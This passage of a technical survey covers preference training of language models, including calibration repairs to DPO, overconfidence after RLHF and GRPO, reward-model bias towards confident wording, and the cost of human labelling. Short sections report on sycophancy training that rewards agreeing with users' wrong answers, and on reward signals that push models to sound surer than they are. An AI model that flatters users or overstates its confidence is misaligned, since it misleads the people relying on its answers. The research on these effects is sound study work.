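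Other researchers cannot repeat the whole experiment because the reward model that judged the replies and one of the two language models were closed. The result still bears directly on quality calibration. The runs that most increased the likelihood of good answers did not produce the best replies, as they should have if training worked by making good answers more likely.

### Repairs that use reward values

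Some researchers have tried to improve DPO by training on the size of the reward as well as on which of two answers is preferred. They use "calibration" to mean that the model's implicit reward matches the actual reward. The trained model may still give a worse answer higher likelihood than a better one.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add two terms to DPO's loss. With s_w and s_l as the log-ratios of policy to reference for the preferred and the other answer, the loss is

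Cal-DPO loss = −log σ(s_w − s_l) + (s_w − 1/(2β))² + (s_l + 1/(2β))²

The squared terms pull the preferred answer's log-ratio up towards 1/(2β) and the rejected answer's down towards −1/(2β). The preferred answer should therefore become more likely than it was under the reference model, so displacement cannot occur on pairs that reach their targets. During training on UltraFeedback, the preferred answers' implicit rewards fell below zero with DPO but stayed positive and kept rising with Cal-DPO.

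The team started from the 7-billion-parameter SFT model behind Zephyr and measured the results on standard tests:

| Test | SFT | DPO | SLiC | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 3.2 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 21.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.1 | 21.8 | 33.7 | 34.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| ARC (science questions) | 58.3 | 61.3 | 55.4 | 63.2 |

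DPO lowered both mathematics scores and Cal-DPO raised them, which fits the idea that displacement does the most harm when the preferred answer is the correct one. But on GSM8K, SLiC did nearly as well as Cal-DPO. The gains in writing were smaller. With GPT-4 as the judge, Cal-DPO beat the preferred TL;DR summaries 59.4% of the time, and DPO beat them 57.6% of the time. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 64.6% for Cal-DPO and 59.4% for DPO.

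Cal-DPO does not guarantee that the preferred answer gets the higher likelihood. Its targets put the two answers' log-ratios about 1/β apart, which is 10 nats when β = 0.1. If the reference model's log-likelihood is 50 nats higher for the rejected answer, it would still be about 40 nats higher after training. Xiao and colleagues also give every preferred answer the same reward of ½ when they have only comparisons, whether the answer is superb or barely adequate.

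Value-based calibration (VCB) uses finer rewards. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Forget Your Reward Values*, give the example of three answers with rewards of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.9. DPO learns only their order, so it may give the second answer a probability closer to the first one's than to the third one's. VCB has a reward model score several samples for each prompt and then trains on pairs of them with the loss

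VCB loss = [β(s₁ − s₂) − (r₁ − r₂)/d]²

where s₁ and s₂ are the log-ratios of the two answers, r₁ and r₂ are their rewards, and d is the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. The loss is zero when the gap in log-ratios is proportional to the gap in rewards. Dividing by d keeps training stable, but it also removes any information about whether one prompt's answers differ more in quality than another's.

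Mao and colleagues tested VCB on Pythia 2.8B. A public reward model scored VCB's outputs above DPO's 58.7% of the time on HH-RLHF and 56.4% on TL;DR. In a small test with two human judges, VCB won 37.5% of comparisons and lost 30.5% on HH-RLHF, and won 45.5% and lost 28.5% on TL;DR, with the rest tied. The method depends on an accurate reward model.

### The probability–quality trade-off

*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) reports that better text is less likely under π_ref, the model from before preference training, which does not show that it is less likely under the trained model. The paper starts from the earlier result that the ideal policy's log-likelihood, log π*(y), equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β minus a constant.

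Suppose someone samples a large collection of texts from π*. The average of log π*(y) over the collection will almost certainly be close to a fixed number, the negative of the policy's entropy. The other two terms must therefore have a nearly constant sum:

average log π_ref(y) + (average reward)/β ≈ constant

If one such collection has a higher average reward than another, its average log-likelihood under the unaligned model must be lower, by an amount proportional to the difference in reward. With β = 0.1, a collection with an average reward 0.5 higher has an average log-likelihood 5 nats lower.

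Tan and colleagues checked this with an RLHF model based on Llama 2 7B. They generated 2,000 texts with each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, and resampled these to build 50,000 large collections. Across the collections, average reward and average log-likelihood under the unaligned model had a correlation of −0.93. But across individual texts the rank correlation was +0.38, so texts that were more likely under the unaligned model tended to have higher rewards.

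Such a reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend among individuals reverses in the group averages. Here the team sampled the groups differently, and higher temperatures gave collections with lower likelihoods and higher rewards. The 50,000 collections come from only 25 sets of texts, so the strong correlation mainly reflects differences among 25 settings. "Quality" means the score of the reward model used in training.

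The trade-off is therefore not evidence against using likelihood to choose between two drafts. It does not involve the aligned model's own likelihood, because the proof holds the average of that likelihood constant. The result for individual texts is more relevant, and it weakly supports using likelihood to choose.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Some researchers think ranking accuracy is the wrong test. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only measure that preference data alone can justify, because it reflects both what people prefer and how often the model writes each text. Ranking accuracy is usually measured on a fixed set of answers, many of which the model would almost never produce. The paper also cites evidence that ranking accuracy correlates little with win rate.

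*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared several models' answers to 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts with the answers already in the dataset, which other models had written. Each model gave its own answer the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons. When a model wrote neither answer in a pair, their likelihoods may depend more on how closely each resembles the model's own style than on which is better.

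Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality either. During DPO training, they tracked it alongside the win rate on 500 responses, judged by GPT-4. Both rose while the model was close to its starting point, but as it moved further away, ranking accuracy kept improving while the win rate fell.

Newer models show a much more extreme version of this split. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to rank answers by average log-probability per token, without a reference model. For pairs, this is SimPO's loss without the margin. One experiment used lists of four responses to driving situations, ordered by the severity of their physical consequences. Llama 2 7B gave the best response the highest score on 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But when it wrote its own text, it repeated the meaningless string "textt" in almost every sample.

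Similar failures occurred in 14 of the 17 base models that Li and colleagues tried, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3. Training had shifted the models' hidden states by nearly the same vector at every position and for every answer. In four of the failed runs, this shift lowered the scores of both preferred and rejected answers by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3 on average. The loss therefore did little to stop the shift, which eventually made a single token dominate. Standard DPO produced the same kind of shift without the collapse. Two Llama base models did collapse under SimPO when the team trained them for three times the usual number of steps.

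The team also compared 17 training runs on UltraFeedback. The better a run ranked held-out answers, the less often two public reward models scored its text above the base model's. A language model can therefore learn to rank answers by likelihood, but high ranking accuracy is no evidence that it writes well. The low scores from 2024 reflect DPO's and RLHF's dependence on the reference model more than any limit on what a model can learn.

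The case for judging a model's writing by win rate is convincing, but win rate does not test the scores that quality calibration concerns. The critics do show that the choice of texts matters. A system that picks the best of its own drafts needs scores that rank those drafts, and how well it ranks other models' answers may be a poor guide to how well it ranks its own.

Mao and colleagues came closest to testing this. They sampled eight replies to each HH-RLHF test prompt from each trained model and compared pairs of them. The order of the log-ratios disagreed with a reward model's order in 22.2% of pairs for DPO, 27.8% for PPO, 30.8% for SLiC and 20.8% for VCB. These results are far better than the near-chance accuracy in the 2024 test, but the source of the texts is not the only difference between the tests. Mao and colleagues used the log-ratio, which is DPO's implicit reward and not the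 model's likelihood, and their reward models matched human choices on this dataset only 68% to 69% of the time. A developer ranking a DPO model's drafts has better grounds for using the log-ratio than for using likelihood alone.

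## What preference training does to a model's confidence in its answers

Preference training usually makes a language model more confident in its answers, often by more than any gain in accuracy justifies. This can worsen probability calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The size of the effect varies between studies, and a few report better calibration, partly because the studies measure confidence in different ways.

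### Calibration before and after RLHF

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gave multiple-choice questions to the pretrained GPT-4 and the version trained with RLHF, and compared each model's confidence in its answers with its accuracy. The pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy closely, and the RLHF model's matched much less well. RLHF had not made the model less capable, since the pretrained model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice questions from a set of exams and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call the comparison a notable exception among model reports.

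In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in Meta's Llama 2 70B. After RLHF, the model's token probabilities generally had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) and were less useful for deciding which answers to withhold.

### Asking the model for its confidence

Tian and colleagues then tested whether RLHF models could state their confidence more accurately than their probabilities expressed it. They used questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA. Many of the models did not give outsiders access to token probabilities, so the team sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer. They compared this with the confidence the model stated when asked for a percentage. The table gives ECE on SciQ, in percentage points:

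| Model | Agreement among ten samples | Stated, with one guess | Stated, with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 25.6 | 23.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4 | 21.9 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| Claude 1 | 21.6 | 26.5 | 15.1 |
| Claude 2 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 26.6 | 19.6 | 10.5 |

On SciQ, most of the improvement came from asking for four possible answers with a probability for each. The idea comes from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. On TriviaQA, a single guess was enough to lower ECE for all five models. On TruthfulQA, ECE was still between 20 and 37 points with four guesses. Asking the model to reason step by step before stating its confidence did not help.

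Better confidence percentages did not always make it easier to decide which answers to withhold. On TriviaQA, asking Claude 1 for four guesses lowered the area under its selective generation curve from 0.92 to 0.81, although part of that drop could come from less accurate answers. The experiment compares two signals from models already trained with RLHF, so it does not show that RLHF improved stated confidence.

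### Why maximising reward raises confidence

Pretraining and SFT minimise cross-entropy, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) concludes from this that a model trained this way should be calibrated on questions like those in its training data, provided it can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or training on right-or-wrong rewards, but it does not rule it out.

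Maximising reward gives the model a different target. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works through the case of two possible answers. As before, the ideal RLHF or DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds between the answers by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

Suppose the reference model gives both answers the same probability and 80% of raters prefer the first, odds of 4 to 1. With β = 1, the best policy chooses the first answer 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so it chooses the first answer 99.9999% of the time. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

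This calculation does not depend on whether the answer is correct. If raters split 80 to 20 on many factual questions and the majority is right 80% of the time, the policy with β = 1 is perfectly calibrated, but the policy with β = 0.1 is almost certain of every answer and right only 80% of the time, so its ECE is 20 points. When most raters share a misconception, that policy is almost certain of a wrong answer.

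Trained models move toward this ideal policy but stop well short of it. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured the probabilities it gave to options A to D in two sets of multiple-choice questions. The DPO model was significantly less well calibrated than the SFT model it started from.

### Reward models favour confident wording

The exponent 1/β explains overconfidence in a model's probabilities. Stated confidence has a further source, because reward models tend to score an answer higher when it sounds sure of itself. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this using RewardBench, a dataset of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. They added a line stating a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy of a response, and 0 to 3 to another. ArmoRM, a reward model based on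 Llama 3 8B, scored the confident copy of the better response higher in 2,884 cases and the unconfident copy higher in 89. The team also tested the implicit reward of a DPO model, Tulu 2 DPO 7B:

| Comparison | Outcome counted | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better and worse response, no confidence stated | Worse response wins | 8% | 25% |
| Two copies of the better response | Confident copy wins | 97% | 60% |
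| Two copies of the worse response | Confident copy wins | 87% | 59% |
| Worse response with high confidence, better one with low | Worse response wins | 59% | 36% |

A stated confidence score alone made ArmoRM choose the worse response more than half the time. The bias was much weaker in the DPO model.

Leng and colleagues tested whether the bias reaches the policy by running PPO with an ordinary reward model and asking for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. ECE was higher than with PPO without these requests in nine of twelve tests for Llama 3 8B, but in only six of twelve for Mistral 7B. The bias therefore seems to affect the policy, though not equally for every model.

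Evidence that ordinary PPO worsens stated confidence is also mixed. In the main results of Leng and colleagues, PPO raised ECE compared with SFT in 11 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 13, although they say that PPO raises it. Rising accuracy can explain some of the falls. When Llama 3 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, PPO raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its ECE from 44 to 26 points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 98% before PPO and almost 100% after.

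### Right-or-wrong rewards

Training without human raters can also make a model overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. On the 2024 questions from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. This kind of reward treats a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer and gives no credit for appropriate uncertainty.

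The team measured ECE and a second error that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This overconfidence error is sometimes larger than the ECE, so it seems to be an average over those bins alone. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with both errors in percentage points:

| Confidence measure | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | Calibration-AUC |
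|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 31.1 | 31.2 | 80% |
| Model probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 24.8 | 36.2 | 75% |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 43.5 | 42.6 | 61% |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 37.2 | 36.3 | 53% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for both the model's probabilities and its stated confidence because accuracy rose. The overconfidence error rose for the probabilities but fell for stated confidence, so whether GRPO makes models more overconfident depends on which measure is used. Calibration-AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell for both. After training, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating them.

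Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, saw the same loss of ranking while training two Qwen2.5-Math models. They scored right and wrong answers to the same question by average log-probability per token. As GRPO raised accuracy, this score became steadily worse at telling the two apart. They attribute this to GRPO giving every right–wrong pair equal weight, including pairs the model already ranks correctly. Training, they say, can then concentrate on easy examples and raise the probability of right and wrong answers together.

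### Training a model to agree with users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether training a model to be sycophantic damages its calibration. Sahoo used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for confident language, and trained a control model on correct trivia answers with SFT.

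On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, ECE was 9.7 points for the original model, 9.9 for the control and 10.3 for the sycophantic model. The difference between the original and sycophantic models was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the "collapse" in the paper's title did not occur. The result does not rule out an effect from stronger training, because the training was short and Qwen3-8B corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts checked beforehand.

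### Why some studies find better calibration

Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, reports a large change in the opposite direction. On 500 GSM8K problems, ECE was 0.65 for the base Llama 3.2 3B and 0.28 for the Instruct version, whose training included RLHF. Cataneo does not specify which confidence score was used, so the result is hard to compare with others.

The task could account for much of the difference. GPT-4's pretrained version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which need only a one-letter answer. GSM8K problems need several steps of reasoning, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts that base models lose their calibration when they reason before answering, because they cannot predict what answer the reasoning will produce. A small base model might also solve few of the problems but have high confidence in its answers. If the Instruct version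 solves more of them, its ECE can fall even if its confidence stays the same or rises, as seems to have happened in Leng and colleagues' GSM8K experiment.

The measured effect of RLHF also depends on the starting model. Comparing a base model with an Instruct model combines the effects of SFT and RLHF. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) separated the two stages and found that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration, while three epochs of RLHF afterwards did little further damage. *SuperHF* (2023) found that RLHF slightly improved the calibration of plain LLaMA on multiple-choice questions, reducing the mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.016, but made calibration worse when training began from an instruction-tuned model.

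Prompt format can also change the result. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that Llama 2 Chat's answers varied more with the wording of a question than the base model's did, so a figure from one phrasing may be unrepresentative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

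This means readers can infer little about the effect of RLHF from a change in ECE unless they also know the accuracy, the confidence score and the starting model, though it doesn't make Cataneo's result wrong.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which makes the model's probabilities less extreme without changing the model itself. It divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If a model gives two options 98% and 2%, a temperature of 2.5 changes them to 83% and 17%. The leading option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired an RLHF model's calibration on several tasks.

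Later results were less encouraging. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, fitted temperatures for four preference-trained models, either on multiple-choice questions like those in the test or on a different kind of data. They also tested CALM, their own method, which fine-tunes the model while adjusting a separate temperature and offset for each token in its vocabulary. It chooses these adjustments to make the model's predictions less concentrated, while the ordinary training loss limits the harm to accuracy. The table gives ECE in percentage points:

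| Model | No repair | Temperature, similar questions | Temperature, other data | CALM, other data | Accuracy before and after CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 17.8 | 2.2 | 25.1 | 10.5 | 66.8%, 64.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 44.7%, 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 59.7%, 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 27.4 | 8.2 | 59.8%, 51.6% |

Temperature scaling worked well when the developer had labelled questions of the same kind, but with other data it worsened the calibration of two of the four models. CALM transferred better, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy by about eight points and Llama's average on five language tests by 5.8 points.

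Matrix scaling is a more flexible version of temperature scaling that can change how the model ranks the answer options. In Sahoo's experiment, fitting it on 200 questions reduced ECE by 40% to 64% and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 points. Sahoo tested it only on other questions from the same five subjects, so it may have the same weakness as a fitted temperature.

Slocum and colleagues instead change the preference objective. Their method, soft preference learning, adds a separate weight α for keeping outputs varied, so the raters' odds are raised to the power 1/α instead of 1/β. In the 80/20 example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the leading answer's probability from 99.9999% to 94%. On multiple-choice questions, models trained with a large enough α were better calibrated than the SFT model and about as accurate as models trained with DPO. Standard DPO still did best on easy and medium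 mathematics problems, and very high values of α reduced text quality.

### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues tried to remove the bias towards confident wording in two ways. PPO-M further trains the reward model on responses with random confidence scores, teaching it to favour high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. PPO-C keeps the original reward model but removes the confidence score before the model sees the response. It then computes

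reward = r + 2(r − average r)(s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the response without its stated confidence, and s is that confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores 1 above the running average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward. If it scores 1 below, the same statement costs 0.8.

PPO-M lowered ECE in 23 of 24 comparisons with ordinary PPO, with similar accuracy and scores on chat tests. But it raised Calibration-AUC in only 13 of them, which suggests that much of the gain came from lower confidence overall rather than from better separating right answers from wrong ones. A version for DPO did better. On Mistral 7B, it lowered ECE in 11 of 12 comparisons with the original DPO model and raised Calibration-AUC in all 12. Neither method needs labels showing which answers are correct, so both train the model to be confident in answers that the reward model scores highly,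 and those answers may be wrong.

### Proper scoring rules and separate rewards

When correct answers are available, developers can reward accurate confidence directly by using a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. One example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70% confidence, 0.25 if it states 50%, and 0.30 if it states 100%.

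RLCR, a method from 2025, adds a Brier penalty to the right-or-wrong reward. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 37.2 points with GRPO to 13.9. Average accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.5%, but the loss was larger on some benchmarks, such as AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two goals. Right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so when a model is overconfident, an update that lowers its confidence also tends to make right answers less likely. Their method, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer, then its confidence score. The reward for correctness changes only how it writes the answer, and the reward for confidence changes only how it writes the score.

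DCPO's confidence target combines the correctness of the answer with the share of correct answers among all those sampled for the question. If six of eight samples are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 87.5% for a right answer and 37.5% for a wrong one. DCPO penalizes the absolute difference between the model's confidence and this target. If the target depended only on whether the answer was right, this penalty would not be a proper scoring rule, because a model with a 70% chance of being right would minimize its expected penalty by reporting 100% confidence. Including the share of correct samples makes the target less extreme.

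DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.8 points. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 25.8 points. On code, DCPO matched GRPO's average accuracy and lowered ECE from 28.7 to 17.5 points. DCPO had the best combination of accuracy and calibration in the comparison, but the results come from its own developers and cover only one model.

### Training the ranking of right over wrong

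Wang and colleagues target the order of the answers instead of the percentages. Their method, CAPO, samples several answers to a question and compares the right ones with the wrong ones. For each pair, let t be the average log-probability per token of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The loss is

loss = log(1 + e^(−t/τ))

where τ sets how sharply the loss responds to t. This is SimPO's loss without the margin, applied to fresh samples with correctness as the label. It gives pairs in the wrong order more weight. With τ = 0.5, a pair in which the wrong answer leads by 1 has about seven times the weight of a pair in which the right answer leads by 1. The method also ignores right answers that the original model finds very unlikely, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers it finds very likely, since they may contain only a small slip. Without this filter, accuracy stalled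 or fell.

For the 7-billion-parameter model on the 2025 AIME questions, a right answer scored above a wrong one 79% of the time with CAPO and 54% of the time with GRPO. CAPO's accuracy was similar or better. When Wang and colleagues used the model's probabilities to help choose among sampled answers to the 2024 and 2025 questions, accuracy was 38.3% with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO, a difference of three questions out of 60. They tested CAPO only on mathematics, and a user could not read its scores as the percentage chance that an answer is right.

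## What human judgements cost and how to need fewer of them

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but training a model to write good summaries or advice depends on people's opinions, which developers pay for by the hour. Labelling a preference dataset of ordinary size costs tens of thousands of dollars with general raters and a few million with experts. Choosing more carefully which pairs to label can reduce the cost considerably. Ratings from users cost almost nothing, but training on them can teach a model to flatter.

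### The price of a preference dataset

The basic labelling cost is a product of four numbers:

cost = pairs × raters per pair × (minutes per judgement ÷ 60) × hourly pay

Stiennon and colleagues released about 64,000 pairs for TL;DR. If one rater judges each pair, and we assume that a judgement takes three minutes and raters earn $20 an hour, each judgement costs $1. Judging 64,000 pairs then costs $64,000 and takes 3,200 hours. If the texts are legal or medical answers, and we assume that an expert needs 20 minutes to compare each pair and earns $100 an hour, each judgement costs about $33. The same number of pairs then costs about $2.1 million and takes more than 21,000 hours, or about eleven people working full time for a year.

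Checking and vendor margin come on top. If second raters repeat a share c of the judgements, and a vendor keeps a share m of the price, the cost rises by a factor of (1 + c)/(1 − m). The table assumes that c is 10% and m is one third:

| 64,000 pairs | General raters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per pair | $64,000 | $2.1 million |
| With 10% checked | $70,000 | $2.3 million |
| With checking and vendor margin | $106,000 | $3.5 million |
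| Three raters per pair and vendor margin, no separate checking | $288,000 | $9.6 million |

The assumed margin comes from Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train and test AI models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors and that its gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

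Published prices suggest that $1 is about right for a short comparison. *RLAIF* (2023) estimated that a human comparison of two summaries cost $0.67, based on Google Cloud's public labelling rates. Labellers' pay varies widely. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for an OpenAI filter took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid their employer $12.50 an hour. In 2025, Mercor said its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average.

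Some well-known datasets are larger than TL;DR:

| Dataset | Comparisons | At $1 each | At $33 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 64,832 | $65,000 | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | about 170,000 | $170,000 | $5.7 million |
| Meta's own data for Llama 2 | about 1.4 million | $1.4 million | $47 million |

The $1 figure is probably too low for the last two, because those raters also wrote the prompts and held whole conversations with the model.

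Labels can cost more than the training that uses them. PPO took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter summarization model, or about $15,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. That is about a quarter of the $64,000 for labels. SLiC-HF avoided the cost of new labels by reusing OpenAI's comparisons.

Ranking several outputs at once, as in InstructGPT, lowers the price per pair. A rater who ranks nine outputs reads nine texts and produces 36 pairs, while 36 separate comparisons would mean reading 72 texts. But the pairs from a ranking overlap, so the reward model learns less from them than from 36 independent pairs, which reduces the saving.

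The returns from buying more labels also diminish quickly. At $1 per comparison, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 costs an extra $297,000. The formula of Aouad and colleagues predicts that this would gain another quarter of the possible reward.

### What AI companies spend on data

The largest vendors of human data now earn hundreds of millions or billions of dollars a year. The Information saw financial documents showing that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

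| Vendor | Period | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | about $870 million |
| Scale AI | 2025, forecast | $2 billion |
| Surge AI | 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| Mercor | 2025, implied by its later growth | about $360 million |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million |

The Scale AI figures come from a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote, and the Surge AI figure comes from Moreau (2026), *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*. Surge had grown without outside investors, and Palazzolo and Weinberg reported in *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* that it had overtaken the better-known Scale AI.

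*Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. That figure is a recent month's revenue, about $167 million, multiplied by twelve, and is higher than the company's revenue to date. As SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out, it also counts everything customers pay, including the large share that goes to the experts.

Growth in this market is not guaranteed. The Information reports that customers have sometimes cut their spending, and that Scale AI missed its revenue and profit targets one year.

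Figures for individual buyers are scarcer. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* reports that OpenAI expects to spend $500 million a year on acquiring training data, falling later to $200 million. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms, an average of about $83 million each.

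### Preference labels are only part of the total

These sums cover preference labels, demonstrations for SFT, rubrics and task environments, which differ widely in price. A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet. An expert writes it once, and a person or a model can then use it to grade any number of answers.

A task environment is software in which a model practises a job, usually with a program that checks whether the model succeeded. SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that copies of websites such as DoorDash often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT agent. The research organisation Epoch AI cites a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, which would exceed Scale AI's 2024 revenue.

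Chinese prices show the same move away from simple labels. According to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a single record of how a user behaved in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of someone carrying out a work task for about 10,000 yuan. An order for 10,000 of the cheaper records costs between $1.5 million and $4.4 million. Buyers have become stricter as prices have risen. They train models with and without a vendor's data to see whether it helps, and blacklist vendors whose data is a mess.

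Vendors do not publish their revenue by product, so their total revenue is only an upper limit on what their customers spend on preference labels. The true amount could be far lower.

### Human data and compute

Labels cost more than compute in the small TL;DR example. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that the same is true of the most advanced models. They added up the estimated 2024 revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For compute, they added up the reported costs of training six leading models of that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the compute total.

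Zhu and Kang support this with two models whose developers published their training costs. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of compute and about 140,000 samples. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 examples. At the same price, its data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the compute. They note that data would still cost more than compute for both models if the assumed price were ten times too high.

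The comparison of industry totals has a serious weakness, because its compute figure counts only the final training run of each model and omits the many experiments developers run first and the models they never release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, more than three times Scale AI's revenue from all its customers that year. The comparison also sets labelling revenue from every customer and project against compute costs for just six models.

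The $100 price is also a guess, and the result for MiniMax-M1 depends on it. Zhu and Kang say a sample would cost that much if a person labelled it, but a developer can also collect existing problems or generate answers with another model. If the average sample cost less than about $3.60, data would be cheaper than compute.

Their growth figures are harder to accept. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs rose 1.3-fold. If the industry earned $2 billion in 2024, an 88-fold rise would mean that it earned only $23 million in 2023, which is implausible given that Scale AI had been operating since 2016. They attribute the rise largely to Mercor, whose annualised revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million. The 88-fold figure looks more like an average of company growth rates than growth in total spending.

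The claim no longer holds for a leading company's whole budget, because spending on compute has grown too large. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes the cost of serving users. Mercor's revenue from all its customers in the first half of 2026 was about a sixteenth of that amount. The claim is more convincing for a small developer who fine-tunes an existing model, because a modest training run can depend on expensive labels.

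### What disagreement adds to the bill

Raters make mistakes, and the usual remedy is to ask several and take the majority. Suppose each pair has a right answer and each rater independently finds it 73% of the time. Three raters can produce a correct majority by all being right or by exactly two being right:

0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27 = 0.82

Each additional pair of raters costs the same but adds less than the pair before. The last column of the table shows how many bits of information a majority label gives about the right answer. A label that is always right gives 1 bit, and a coin toss gives 0.

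| Raters per pair | Majority is right | Cost of 64,000 pairs at $1 a judgement | Information per pair |
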